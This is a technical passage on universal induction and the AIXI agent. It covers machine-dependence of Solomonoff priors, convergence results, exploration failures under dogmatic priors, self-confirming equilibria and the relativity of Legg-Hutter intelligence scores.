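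The best reply is to restrict the set of machines. If the languages that people would seriously propose have short translators between them, their priors differ by bounded factors, and ordinary amounts of data bring them into agreement. Leike and Hutter consider requiring short translators in both directions between a candidate machine and a reference machine. This rules out Müller's odd machine, but they point out that it only moves the arbitrary choice to the reference machine. By their own figures, it also admits some dogmatic priors, which can keep an agent from learning.

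### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to avoid choosing a reference machine. He gives an example of an odd machine that easily simulates the ordinary one but is hard for the ordinary one to simulate. This suggests that unnatural machines are hard to simulate, and that a machine's naturalness could be measured by how often other machines come to simulate it by chance.

To make this precise, he defines a random walk on the universal machines. After a machine reads one random bit of its program, it treats the remaining bits as some machine would, possibly a different one. The walk moves to that machine and repeats the process with a new random bit, always staying among universal machines. If the walk had a stationary distribution, meaning long-run shares of time at each machine that add up to 1, these shares could serve as weights for averaging over all machines. The average would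 give each string a probability that doesn't depend on any one machine.

Müller proves that no stationary distribution exists. He constructs an endless chain of different universal machines in which machine number i turns into the next one after i random bits, unless all of those bits are 0. The probability that the walk never leaves the chain is

(1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × … ≈ 0.289.

With at least this probability, the walk never returns to its starting point, which rules out a stationary distribution.

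Another proof that no stationary distribution exists relies on renaming the outputs. A computable rule can permute the strings, for example by swapping all 0s and 1s. For every universal machine, there is another that runs the same computation and then applies the rule to its output. Replacing every machine with its renamed version leaves the random walk unchanged, so a stationary distribution would have to give a string and its renamed version the same probability. Repeated renaming can turn any string into infinitely many others, which would all have the same probability, and that probability could only be 0.

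Some smaller sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, a certain string of bits in the input resets every machine in the set to one fixed universal machine. The resulting probabilities depend on which string and machine are chosen. Renaming the outputs also turns any such set into another that works equally well, so no set is uniquely natural.

Müller compares renaming to choosing a data format. We can describe the state of a gas in a box by listing the particles' positions before or after their velocities, and nothing about the gas makes one order correct. He concludes that every attempt to eliminate the machine-dependent constants must fail.

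This conclusion holds for methods that treat all encodings alike. Someone with independent grounds for preferring one encoding could still use them to choose a machine, though nobody has shown what those grounds would be. Restricting the set of machines can also remove part of the arbitrariness. For example, a single machine may favour the string 10111 over 01000. But a set of machines that has a stationary distribution and contains the 0–1 swap of each of its members gives both strings the same probability.

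### Neth's dilemma

No program can compute a universal prior, so anyone making actual predictions has to use something else. The standard response is that programs can approximate one, for example by searching for short programs within a time limit. Neth argues that this response undermines the appeal to convergence.

In his argument, a usable approximation is a probability law p. It must be computable, or nobody could use it, and it must obey the rules of probability, because a person whose probabilities break them may accept a series of bets that together lose money whatever happens. By Putnam's diagonal argument, p gives probability 0 to some computable sequence D. Another approximation p′ may give D a positive probability. The two then disagree about which events have probability 0, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer guarantees that they merge.

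Two universal priors, p and p′, may even move further apart. Neth cites a result by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart (2018) that if p′ gives positive probability to an event that has probability 0 under p, then p′ also gives positive probability to polarisation, where the largest difference between the probabilities they assign approaches 1 as both are updated on the same data.

If p is a fair coin, for example, Putnam's construction gives a sequence of only 0s. Let p′ give half its weight to the law that produces only 0s and half to the fair coin. After twenty 0s, p′ is almost certain that only 0s will follow, while p still gives this probability 0. Each further 0 brings their disagreement closer to 1.

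Two approximations can differ because they start from different machines or because they approximate the same machine in different ways, so agreeing on a natural machine would not remove the problem. More computing time doesn't help either. If a computable rule sets how long to search after each history, the whole procedure is a single program, and the diagonal argument applies to it.

If we admitted only approximations that agree on which events have probability 0, they would all give probability 0 to the diagonal sequence of each one. That assumes more about the world than computability, and Solomonoff's prior was meant to avoid such assumptions. Its defenders therefore have to choose between an incomputable prior, which nobody can use to make predictions, and computable priors, which may never agree.

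One objection is that the approximation is only a tool for reporting one's probabilities, which themselves come from the incomputable prior. Neth accepts that this would avoid the dilemma if it were possible, but he doubts that it is, because a physical agent can plausibly represent and act on only a computable prior.

Another reply limits how much the dilemma matters. If two approximations both dominate the law μ that produces the data, they both merge with μ and therefore with each other. Lasting disagreement requires a source that at least one of them fails to dominate. People who agree on which sources are realistic, for example those that programs can simulate reasonably fast, can include all of them in their approximations. But they have to agree in advance, so accepting this reply means giving up the claim that the prior is free of assumptions. Neth notes that subjective Bayesians,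 who regard a prior as a personal starting point, never made that claim.

### Missing probability as ignorance

A universal mixture M assigns probabilities to the next symbol that add up to less than 1. Wood and colleagues show that after n symbols the shortfall is at least a constant times 2^(−K(n)). If a computable law μ produces the data, the shortfall goes to 0 with μ-probability 1, because M's probabilities for 0 and 1 converge to μ's, which add up to 1.

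Rescaling the forecasts at each step is one way to make their probabilities sum to one. *On the Computability of AIXI* describes another, the measure mixture, which removes the contribution of every program that stops printing. The remainder is a probability measure up to a constant factor.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider two readings of the missing probability. On the termination reading, it is the chance that the sequence ends. They prove that exactly one probability law over finite and infinite sequences fits this reading. Under that law, the probability that the whole sequence is x is ν(x) − ν(x0) − ν(x1).

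On the credal reading, a program that stops printing has only stopped making predictions, and the missing probability represents ignorance about what comes next. The semimeasure stands for a credal set, the set of all probability laws that give each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. In Section 1's example, M gave 0 a probability of 0.6 and 1 a probability of 0.3. The termination reading takes the remaining 0.1 as the probability that the sequence ends here. On the credal reading, the probability of a 0 lies anywhere between 0.6 and 0.7, a range that includes the rescaled value. Unlike the set of all universal mixtures, this credal set narrows as data arrive, because the missing probability goes to 0.

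The choice matters for an agent that seeks reward. On the termination reading, the agent receives no reward after the sequence ends. On the credal reading, each policy has a range of expected rewards, and the agent needs a rule for comparing ranges. Wyeth and Hutter use the Choquet integral, which generalises expected value and here equals the lowest expected reward across the laws in the credal set. If 0 is the lowest possible reward, the worst case after a break is reward 0 forever, which has the same value as termination. The standard definition of value therefore fits both readings.

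The two readings can diverge if 0 is not a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of a "perilous" environment. Action 1 always pays 1. Action 2 pays 2, but each time there is a chance of 1/2 that the environment stops before paying. The reward at step t counts with weight 2^(−t), so always choosing action 1 has a value of 1. Under a policy of always choosing action 2, the environment is still running at step t with probability 2^(−t). On the termination reading its value is

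2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3,

so action 1 is better. On the credal reading, the worst case after a break still pays 1 per step, because no lower reward exists. This adds another 2/3, for a total of 4/3, and action 2 becomes the better choice.

An agent that treats the missing probability as the chance of termination gains by ending the sequence if every reward is negative. Wyeth and Hutter mention earlier work on the suicidal behaviour of such agents. An agent that follows the worst-case rule has no such incentive, because it counts the missing probability as the worst possible reward for ever.

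Another advantage of the worst-case rule is that a program can approximate its value from below for suitable non-negative utility functions. Under the termination reading, a program generally can't do this if rewards can be negative. Wyeth and Hutter caution that this advantage doesn't directly make AIXI easier to approximate, because the known approximations need only a weaker property.

They leave open which reading is right. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability matches an agent's real chance of death. But the credal reading doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst, and they suggest that a philosophically justified form of rescaling might be an alternative.

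## Why nothing is guaranteed about untried actions

Solomonoff's theorem averages M's squared errors over the sequences that μ may produce, so an error after a history x counts in proportion to μ(x). If μ(x) is one in a million, even a completely wrong forecast after x adds at most a millionth to the total. If μ(x) is 0, the forecast after x adds nothing, so the theorem does not restrict it.

For example, suppose that μ prints only 1s. We can combine a universal mixture, given weight 0.01, with the law that prints one 0 and then 1s forever, given weight 0.99. The result is universal by the mixing lemma of Section 5, and after a first symbol of 0 it gives the next 1 a probability of at least 0.99. If we instead add the law that prints only 0s, the new mixture gives another 0 a probability of at least 0.99. Either law raises the bound on M's total squared error by at most half of ln 100, or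 about 2.3. Data from μ cannot show which forecast was better, because μ never prints a 0.

The missing guarantee is harmless if the task is only to predict. Nobody needs a forecast for a history that never happens, and μ doesn't define a correct one, because μ(xb)/μ(x) is then 0/0. But an agent has to compare actions before it takes one, and its environment determines what each would lead to. The agent's forecasts about untaken actions can therefore be wrong, and it relies on them to choose.

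### The symbol that did not come

M's forecasts do converge for symbols that could have come next in the actual history but didn't, which are easy to confuse with histories that never happen. M's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to at most 1, so if the probability of the true symbol approaches 1, the probability of the other must approach 0. Some predictors that closely resemble M don't have this constraint on their probabilities.

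*Sequential Predictions Based on Algorithmic Complexity* (Hutter, 2005) studies a predictor that keeps only the largest term in M's sum over programs. It replaces M(x) with m(x) = 2^(−Km(x)), where the monotone complexity Km(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x or some extension of x. Its forecast for the next symbol b is m(b|x) = m(xb)/m(x). On a sequence whose shortest program has k bits, the forecast for the symbol that comes next differs from 1 at most k times, and the shortfalls add up to at most k/2. The forecasts for the symbols that don't come add up to at most 2^k. With a 100-bit program, the bounds on these two sums are 50 and about 10^30.

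The second bound is so weak because the forecasts for 0 and 1 can add up to more than 1. Hutter constructs a universal machine on which this happens. It reads 64 bits. If all are 0, it prints 0s forever. If all are 1, it runs the rest of its input on an ordinary universal machine. Each of the other 2^64 − 2 inputs makes it print a different number of 0s and then a 1. On the sequence of only 0s, the shortest program for another 0 and the shortest program for a 1 both have 64 bits, so m gives both symbols the value 1. This continues for nearly 2^64 steps. Over the same steps, M's probabilities for a 1 add up to only about 64 ln 2, or 44, because M counts all the programs, and for most of these steps the programs that print another 0 vastly outnumber the one that prints a 1.

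Hutter also proves a bound proportional to k³, but its constant depends on the machine and can be exponentially large. On random data, m may not converge at all. Km is always a whole number, so m's forecast is always a power of 1/2, such as 1, 1/2 or 1/4, and can't approach a true probability of 3/8.

### Environments that respond to actions

To discuss untried actions, we need environments that respond to what an agent does. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, the agent takes an action at each step and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history lists all the actions, observations and rewards so far. A policy π gives the next action for every history, possibly at random. An environment μ gives the probability of each response (an observation with its reward) after any history and action.

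An environment μ and a policy π together define a probability distribution over histories, which we write μ^π. The environment alone does not, because it leaves the actions open. The probability of a history under μ^π is the product, over all its steps, of the probability that π takes the action and the probability that μ gives the response.

The agent doesn't know μ, so it uses a mixture ξ of environments and updates their weights by Bayes' rule. After some history, the weight of an environment ν is proportional to its starting weight times the probability ν gave to the observed responses. The probabilities of the agent's own actions are the same for every environment, so they cancel. The agent therefore learns nothing about the environment from taking an action until a response arrives. If two environments give the same probabilities to the responses after every action taken so far, the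 ratio of their weights has not changed.

The value of a policy is its expected discounted future reward. If the discount factor is γ and the coming rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, it is the expected value of

(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …).

The factor 1 − γ keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a policy that earns 0.5 at every step has value 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the next reward makes up 10 per cent of the total weight and the next 44 rewards make up 99 per cent. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI follows the policy with the highest value under a universal mixture of environments.

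### Learning the value of one's own policy

Suppose the true environment μ has positive weight w(μ) in the mixture ξ, and the agent follows some policy π. Combining every environment in the mixture with π gives an ordinary mixture of laws over histories, ξ^π, which assigns every history at least w(μ) times its probability under μ^π. This is the dominance condition from sequence prediction, so ξ^π merges strongly with μ^π. A policy's value is the expected value of a number between 0 and 1, so its values under two laws differ by at most the largest difference between the probabilities that the laws assign to the same event. The value the agent assigns to its own policy therefore converges to the true value with μ^π-probability 1.

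This result is called on-policy value convergence. It holds for every policy, including AIXI's, and doesn't require stationarity. According to the thesis, Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence proved a weaker version, in which the error goes to 0 only on average over histories. With a fixed discount factor, weak merging is enough for convergence, because rewards in the distant future hardly count. Almost weak merging still makes the average error over time go to 0. This applies to an agent that uses the speed prior in an environment whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time.

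The thesis also states the result for m, the predictor based on monotone complexity, on the grounds that m dominates every computable environment. But the merging theorem applies only to probability laws and semimeasures, and m is neither. If the reward is 1 with probability 3/8 and 0 otherwise, m's forecast never comes within 1/8 of the correct one.

On-policy convergence guarantees only that the agent's value estimate approaches the true value for the policy it follows. Another policy may have a much higher value in μ, but if the agent underestimates that value, it has no reason to switch and may never discover the error.

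### Two levers

Suppose an agent can pull one of two levers at each step. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B either always gives a reward of 1 or always gives 0, and the agent assigns probability p to the first possibility. The discount factor is 0.9.

Pulling A for ever has value 0.5. The alternative is to pull B once and then stay with the better lever. If B pays 1, this has value 1. If B pays 0, the agent loses one step and returns to A, which gives 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Trying B therefore has the expected value

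p + 0.45(1 − p),

and this exceeds 0.5 only if p is greater than 1/11, or about 0.09.

With p = 0.05, trying B has value 0.4775, which is less than the 0.5 from A, so the agent pulls A. It expects a reward of 0.5 from A under either hypothesis about B, so receiving that reward leaves p at 0.05, and the agent keeps pulling A forever. If B gives a reward of 1, the agent gets half the reward it could, even though all its forecasts are correct and it knows the exact value of its own policy.

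The true law gains weight only when the mixture's forecast is wrong (Section 2). This agent's forecasts are never wrong, so the hypothesis that B yields 1 never gains weight.

The agent does take the value of information into account. If somebody told it for free what B pays, its expected value would rise from 0.5 to 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.525, a gain of 0.025. If it pulls the lever to find out, it loses 0.05 when B pays nothing, so the expected loss is 0.0475, which is more than the gain. A sufficiently patient agent would try B. With discount factor γ, the agent tries B only if its prior probability that B pays 1 exceeds (1 − γ)/(2 − γ), which is 1/101 for γ = 0.99. This threshold is positive for every γ below 1, so for each such γ some priors prevent the trial.

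Some agents try B but give up too soon. Suppose a good lever B pays 1 with probability 0.8 on each pull, a bad one pays 1 with probability 0.2, and both pay 0 otherwise. The agent starts with even odds that B is good. Each 1 multiplies those odds by 4, and each 0 divides them by 4. With γ = 0.9, the best policy under these beliefs is to pull B until the 0s outnumber the 1s by two, then switch to A permanently. At the switch, the agent's probability that B is good is 1/17. If B is good, the agent still abandons it with probability (0.2/0.8)², or 1 in 16. It then earns 0.5 per step instead of 0.8, and its belief stays at 1/17 forever.

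We chose the prior by hand in these examples, but a universal prior can have the same effect. Leike and Hutter construct universal priors that keep AIXI to a single policy. An agent that had to pull every lever now and then would learn what reward B gives, but it would lose some reward by pulling worse levers.

### A credal set that does not narrow

Now suppose the agent has a credal set for "B pays 1" that runs from 0.05 to 0.95, instead of a single probability. While it pulls only A, Bayes' rule leaves every probability in the set unchanged, so after a million pulls the range is still 0.05 to 0.95.

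This set meets the condition under which the sets of priors in Section 5 contract. Every prior in it is within a factor of 10 of the prior that gives both hypotheses about B probability 1/2. The conclusion of the argument in Section 5 also holds, since all the priors agree with the true law about lever A's next response. But that argument covers only forecasts along the history that occurs, and this history contains no information about B.

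Whether the range ever narrows depends on how the agent decides. Under the worst-case rule from Section 5, the agent values a trial of B using the least favourable probability, 0.05. This gives 0.4775, so it pulls A for ever. An agent that used the middle of the range would value the trial at 0.725 and pull B at once. That single pull would move every probability in the set to 0 or to 1.

### Self-confirming equilibrium

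*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) defines an equilibrium in which each player's strategy is a best response to what the player believes about the others, and these beliefs are correct about everything that happens when the game is played. Beliefs about situations that never arise may be wrong, and the players can repeat the game as often as they like without seeing anything that contradicts them. The agent that pulls lever A forever is in a one-player version of this equilibrium.

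In a Nash equilibrium, by contrast, each strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that don't arise. This difference can change the outcome of a game. Suppose two neighbours each get 1 if they leave a dispute alone. Either can call an arbiter, who doesn't know who called and awards 3 to one neighbour and 0 to the other. Each believes the arbiter would favour the other, so neither calls, and neither learns anything about the arbiter. No Nash equilibrium has this outcome, because if both knew how the arbiter decides, at least one would have an even or better chance of winning. That neighbour's expected payoff from calling would be at least 1.5, so they would call.

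Fudenberg and Levine describe how the two kinds of equilibrium can differ and give conditions under which they coincide, but one of these conditions was too weak. Their Theorem 4 stated that a self-confirming equilibrium has the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium if it has a property they called consistency and meets other conditions on beliefs. *Strongly Consistent Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Kamada, 2010) gives a counterexample.

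The credal version of the lever problem also has a counterpart in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and Model Uncertainty*, where Battigalli, Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues (2015) study players who dislike options with unknown odds. They prove that the set of self-confirming equilibria grows as this dislike gets stronger. A player who repeats one strategy in a stationary environment learns the distribution of its payoffs but not the payoffs of the other strategies, which become less attractive as the dislike grows. Battigalli and colleagues describe the result as a kind of status quo bias. With the two levers, the range from 0.05 to 0.95 keeps an agent that follows the worst-case rule from trying the unknown lever, but does not stop an agent that uses the middle of the range.

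### Predicting actions together with observations

AIXI predicts the responses to its actions but not the actions themselves, as if it stood outside the world. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare it to a person playing a video game. A real agent is part of its environment, so it seems natural to use one universal mixture to predict actions and responses together. Wyeth and Hutter analyse such an agent, which they call joint AIXI. To evaluate an action, it adds the action to the history and uses the joint mixture to predict what follows.

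In a joint mixture, each component is a law for actions as well as responses, so the agent's actions no longer cancel from the posterior weights. A component gains weight when it predicts the agent's action well. In the two-lever example, the mixture might give equal weight to two joint laws. Under the first, the agent pulls A with probability 0.9 at each step and B pays 1. Under the second, the agent pulls A with probability 0.5 and B pays 0. After ten pulls of A, the first law is 357 times as probable as the second. Pulling B next would favor the second law by a factor of 5, but the agent would still expect B to pay 1 with a probability of about 0.986.

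The agent is now nearly certain about B without ever having pulled it. Its belief comes entirely from how the prior happened to pair habits with payoffs, regardless of what B really pays. If the pairing were reversed, the same ten pulls would convince the agent that B pays nothing. Wyeth and Hutter relate this behaviour to evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it indicates about the world as well as by what it causes.

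Solomonoff's theorem would still guarantee correct forecasts if some computable law produced the whole sequence, including the actions. But an agent like AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, so its actions might not follow such a law. Wyeth and Hutter therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

The joint mixture can then fail to predict even a very simple environment. Suppose every action is 0 or 1 and the response copies it. AIXI's mixture contains this copying environment, so it learns to predict the copies whatever the actions are. The corresponding question for M is whether it can learn that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it when the odd-numbered bits are arbitrary. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* listed this as unsolved, with the remark that any child would soon see the pattern. Two years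 later, *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) proved that M's probability for the copied bit does not converge to 1 on some sequences of this kind, none of which a program can generate.

Wyeth and Hutter extend the result to joint AIXI. For a suitable sequence of actions, the joint mixture's probability for the next copy falls short of 1 by some fixed amount infinitely often, so the product of these probabilities goes to 0. The copying environment gives the same responses probability 1. The joint mixture therefore doesn't dominate even this environment.

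The failure comes from the probability that M leaves unassigned. Lattimore and colleagues show that rescaling M's forecasts, as Solomonoff preferred, removes the problem. The rescaled forecasts converge to 1 on the bits that a program can predict from the history without ever being wrong, however irregular the rest of the sequence is. Rescaling makes no such difference to most other results of the theory.

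Their proof bounds the total weight of the programs that print the history x and then the wrong bit. A program can check each bit against the pattern, so the first violation marks a definite end point, and one can treat everything up to there as a finite string with a complete description. The total weight of these programs is therefore at most about 2^(−K(x)). A theorem by Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky implies that 2^(−K(x)) becomes negligible compared with M(x) on every infinite sequence, so M's probability for the wrong bit goes to 0 even without rescaling. On the bad sequences, M keeps assigning some probability to the output stopping.

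The rescaled joint mixture therefore learns every deterministic computable environment, whatever actions the agent takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this result extends to random environments, but the question is open. They also don't know whether the unscaled version fails in practice, because joint AIXI's own policy may never produce the adversary's actions. The positive result covers only responses to actions the agent takes, so it has the same limit as on-policy convergence.

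The joint laws can also be combined without treating actions as evidence. Wyeth and Hutter first convert each joint law into an environment by keeping only its forecasts for the responses, then mix these environments. In the lever example, ten pulls of A would leave the belief about B at 1/2. The new mixture dominates AIXI's, so it learns everything that AIXI's mixture learns about its own policy.

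Wyeth and Hutter favour the reflective oracles of Section 4, which remove the need to assume an adversary. Meulemans and colleagues prove that their self-predicting agents come to play, at least approximately, what they call a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs about the world and itself. Those beliefs can still be wrong about actions the agent never takes.

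## Universal priors that keep an agent from learning

In the two-lever examples, an agent ignored the better lever because its prior made the expected loss from trying it look too large. AIXI's prior covers every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that, whatever the prior, there are environments where AIXI explores too little to find the better action. Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that on some universal machines, AIXI follows an arbitrary policy chosen in advance and never tries anything else as long as that policy earns a little reward.

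### AIXI's definition

AIXI uses a mixture ξ of all lower semicomputable environments, with weights of about 2^(−K(ν)). Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy can have under ξ after the history h. It satisfies

V*(h) = max over a of Σ ξ(o, r | h, a) · [(1 − γ)r + γV*(h, a, o, r)],

where a is the next action and the sum runs over all observations o and rewards r that may follow. AIXI takes an action that attains the maximum. If several actions tie, it may take any of them.

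V* appears on both sides, so to compare two actions AIXI has to work out what it would do after each possible response, then after the responses to that, and so on. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, a best policy exists if rewards are bounded, the discount weights have a finite sum, and there are finitely many actions and responses. Finding that policy is much harder. With two actions, two possible responses and γ = 0.9, the first 44 steps carry 99 per cent of the discount weight and can unfold in 4^44 ways, or about 3 × 10^26. Also, no program can compute ξ exactly.

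### Why AIXI stops exploring

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000, in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, and claimed that it was asymptotically optimal for every problem "of relevance". He also claimed in his overview, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, that AIXI is universally optimal. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), he later conjectured a weaker property, that in every computable environment AIXI acts optimally on average in the long run. With this weaker property, AIXI could keep exploring forever, as long as it explored less and less often.

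Orseau (2010) refuted the conjecture in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*. The proof's key idea is that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

For example, suppose lever A always pays 0.5, while lever B either never pays or pays 0 before some step k and 1 from then on. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2, k = 1 a probability of 1/4, k = 2 a probability of 1/8, and so on. If it pulls B at step 4 and gets nothing, the first four values of k are ruled out, and the probability that B will ever pay falls to 1/17. This is below the threshold of 1/11 from Section 6 (for γ = 0.9), so the agent switches to A and never pulls B again. If B starts paying at step 1,000, the agent earns half of what it could from then on.

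Each trial here gives up the same amount of reward, while the expected gain shrinks with every failure. AIXI's mixture is far richer than this one, but Orseau extended the result to infinite horizons and to any fixed prior, so no choice of universal machine avoids it. We can't tell from the theorem how much AIXI loses in environments we might care about.

### A machine that makes every policy optimal

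Leike and Hutter construct two universal priors that make AIXI behave badly. The simpler one, the indifference prior, is for an agent that has a finite lifetime of m steps and gives no weight to rewards after step m. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1. We can define ξ by feeding coin tosses and the agent's actions to a universal machine U and reading its output as observations and rewards.

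Leike and Hutter build another machine, U′, that first reads m extra bits, one for each step of the agent's lifetime. If the bit for a step is 1, U′ swaps the agent's action for the other one before passing it to U, and if the bit is 0, it passes the action on unchanged. The extra bits are coin tosses, so U receives 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the agent does. The agent's actions therefore don't affect the probabilities of the responses. Every policy has the same value, so AIXI's actions depend only on how it breaks ties.

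Experience doesn't help the agent, because each step has its own bit. If action 0 earns a reward at the first step, the agent can infer something about the first bit, but it learns nothing about the second. With more than two actions, the same construction works if U′ rotates the actions instead of swapping them.

U′ is universal because a program can begin with m zeros, which switch off the swapping. An agent that lives for a million steps needs a machine with a million such bits, and if we lengthen its life without changing the machine, its later actions matter again. Leike and Hutter therefore call the machine unnatural. They compare it to a known weakness of Solomonoff's bound for deterministic sequences, which doesn't rule out m errors in the first m symbols if the shortest program for the sequence has more than m bits.

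### The dogmatic prior

The second construction also works for agents that live forever. Pick any computable policy π, and let ν be an environment that behaves as follows. As long as the agent follows π, ν gives each response the same probability as ξ does. From the agent's first departure onwards, it gives reward 0 forever. A program can check each action against π, so ν is in AIXI's class. For a small positive number ε, the mixture

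ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ

is then universal by the mixing lemma of Section 5. Its weights form a dogmatic prior.

Leike and Hutter prove that if an agent has followed π throughout a history h, and the value of π after h is above ε under ξ, then π's next action is the only optimal one under ξ′. An agent that uses ξ′ therefore keeps following π as long as that value stays above ε.

To see why, take ε = 0.1. The starting weights are 0.5 for ν and 0.05 for ξ. While the agent follows π, both give the same probability to every response, so Bayes' rule never changes the ratio of 10 to 1. The posterior weight of ν is

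0.5 / (0.5 + 0.05) = 0.909,

which leaves 0.091 for ξ.

The agent now compares following π with departing from it. Following π has the same value under ν as under ξ, and by assumption this is more than 0.1. Departing is worth 0 under ν. Under ξ it can't be worth more than 1, the highest possible value. The average is therefore at most

0.909 × 0 + 0.091 × 1 = 0.091,

so the agent stays with π. For general ε, the posterior weights are 1/(1 + ε) and ε/(1 + ε). Departing is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), which is always less than ε.

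Suppose π pulls lever A forever, where A gives a reward of 0.5 and B would give 1. Once the agent has learned A's reward, it compares 0.5 with at most 0.091 for trying B, and keeps pulling A. In Section 6, a sufficiently patient agent tried lever B because a failed trial wasted only one step. Here the agent expects to lose all future reward if the trial fails, so the comparison doesn't depend on γ and patience makes no difference.

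### Correct forecasts, wrong actions

The dogmatic prior is consistent with Solomonoff's theorem. ξ′ assigns any history that follows π exactly 0.55 times the probability that ξ does, so the two mixtures make identical forecasts as long as the agent follows π. The agent's estimate of its own policy's value still converges to the true value. The agent is wrong about what would happen if it departed from π, and following π produces no data about that.

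*Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) argues instead that arbitrarily poor decisions don't contradict Solomonoff's error bounds because the bounds, though finite, can be arbitrarily large on a particular sequence. This is true, but poor decisions don't require large errors. The agent that pulls lever A forever makes no more forecasting errors than it would with ξ.

Leike and Hutter give an example in which the agent guesses the bits of a sequence and earns 1 for each correct guess. Let π be a policy that gets every third bit right and the others wrong. With γ = 0.9, its value stays between 0.30 and 0.37, well above 0.1. If the sequence is computable and the agent sees the correct bit after each guess, it learns to forecast the next bit almost perfectly. It still guesses wrong two times out of three, and so earns less on average than it would by tossing a coin, because it expects to lose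 all future reward if it guesses right when π would guess wrong.

The threat fails if the agent cares only about the next reward. Whenever π is about to guess wrong, following it is worth almost nothing and guessing right is worth about 0.091, so the agent guesses right. The reward of 1 then rules out ν, and after that the agent acts on ξ alone. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI succeeds at sequence prediction with this one-step horizon.

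The construction also needs environments where a mistake can lower reward forever. Leike and Hutter mention an exception, the class of ergodic Markov decision processes. In these environments, the next response depends only on the latest observation and action, and every policy keeps returning to every state. A Bayesian agent whose horizon grows without limit is asymptotically optimal in this class, because no mistake is permanent and the growing horizon makes the reward lost to a detour small compared with the reward still to come.

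### Imitating any computable policy

In the theorem above, the agent may abandon π once π is worth ε or less. If the agent discounts the future, we can choose ε so small that abandoning π hardly affects its total reward.

Suppose we want AIXI to earn within 0.01 of what π earns. With γ = 0.9, the rewards after the first 44 steps have a total weight of less than 0.01, so AIXI only needs to follow π for 44 steps. There are finitely many histories of at most 44 steps. After each of them, π has a positive value under ξ, because ξ includes an environment that produces that history and then gives a reward of 1 at every step. If we set ε below the smallest of these values, AIXI follows π for the first 44 steps.

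The result holds in every environment, even an uncomputable one, because the argument only concerns what the agent does. If the agent has a finite lifetime, π needn't be computable either, since a program can store π's actions in a table. So for any policy of such an agent, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy for its whole lifetime.

### Legg-Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of machine intelligence in 2007. It scores a policy by its average value over all computable environments, where each environment ν has its universal weight w(ν):

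Υ(π) = Σ w(ν) · (value of π in ν).

This average is the value of π under ξ, which AIXI maximises. So AIXI has the highest possible score, provided the measure and the agent use the same universal machine.

AIXI can score close to the minimum if its prior uses a different machine from the one that defines the score. An agent that minimises reward under ξ gets the lowest score. A program can copy that agent's first 44 actions from a table, so some computable policy scores within 0.01 of the minimum. A dogmatic prior makes AIXI imitate this policy closely enough to score within 0.01 of it, and therefore within 0.02 of the minimum on the original measure.

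We can also keep AIXI fixed and change the measure used to score it. Consider an environment that gives reward 0 forever if the agent's first action is the one AIXI would take, and reward 1 forever otherwise. If we give this environment a weight of 0.99 and the original mixture a weight of 0.01, AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.99. By the imitation result, a policy that does nothing can also come arbitrarily close to the top score on a suitable machine.

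A Legg-Hutter score therefore means little unless we also know which universal Turing machine it is based on. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. It has no invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity.

### Pareto optimality

Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is also Pareto optimal, whichever universal machine defines its prior. This means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter show that in the class of all computable environments, every policy is Pareto optimal.

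If a rival does better than a policy π in some environment, it does worse in another, even if π always pulls a lever that pays 0. Since the rival does better somewhere, the two policies must take different actions after some history that both can reach. Consider an environment that first produces this history, then pays 1 forever if the agent takes π's next action and 0 forever otherwise. This environment is computable, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action, and the rival does worse than π in it.

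Given any policy and any rival, the class of all computable environments contains one where the policy does better than the rival. Every policy is therefore Pareto optimal in this class, so Pareto optimality can't distinguish AIXI from an agent that acts at random. The environments needed to show this are simple enough that the result also holds for much smaller classes.

### How unnatural are these machines?

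One might object that nobody would choose a machine with a dogmatic prior by accident. The test from Section 5, which requires short translators to and from a reference machine, excludes some strange machines. For example, the indifference prior fails it if the agent's lifetime is long, because U′ needs m bits to imitate U.

The dogmatic prior can pass this test. Leike and Hutter's figures imply that the dogmatic machine needs about 4 bits to imitate the reference machine when ε = 0.1. In the other direction, the translator has to describe the reference machine, π and ε, so it is short if π is a simple rule such as "always pull A". A 4-bit translator adds at most about 1.4 to the bound on M's total squared error in prediction, but the same 4 bits can determine whether an agent ever pulls lever B.

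There is still good reason to doubt that ordinary machines produce such behaviour. On a machine that nobody has tampered with, the program for ν has to describe ξ, π and the punishment. If that program is 200 bits long, ν starts with a weight of about 2^(−200), and the threat has almost no effect on the agent's choice. The mixture also contains environments with programs of similar length that punish the agent for following π, and these should roughly cancel out the threat from ν.

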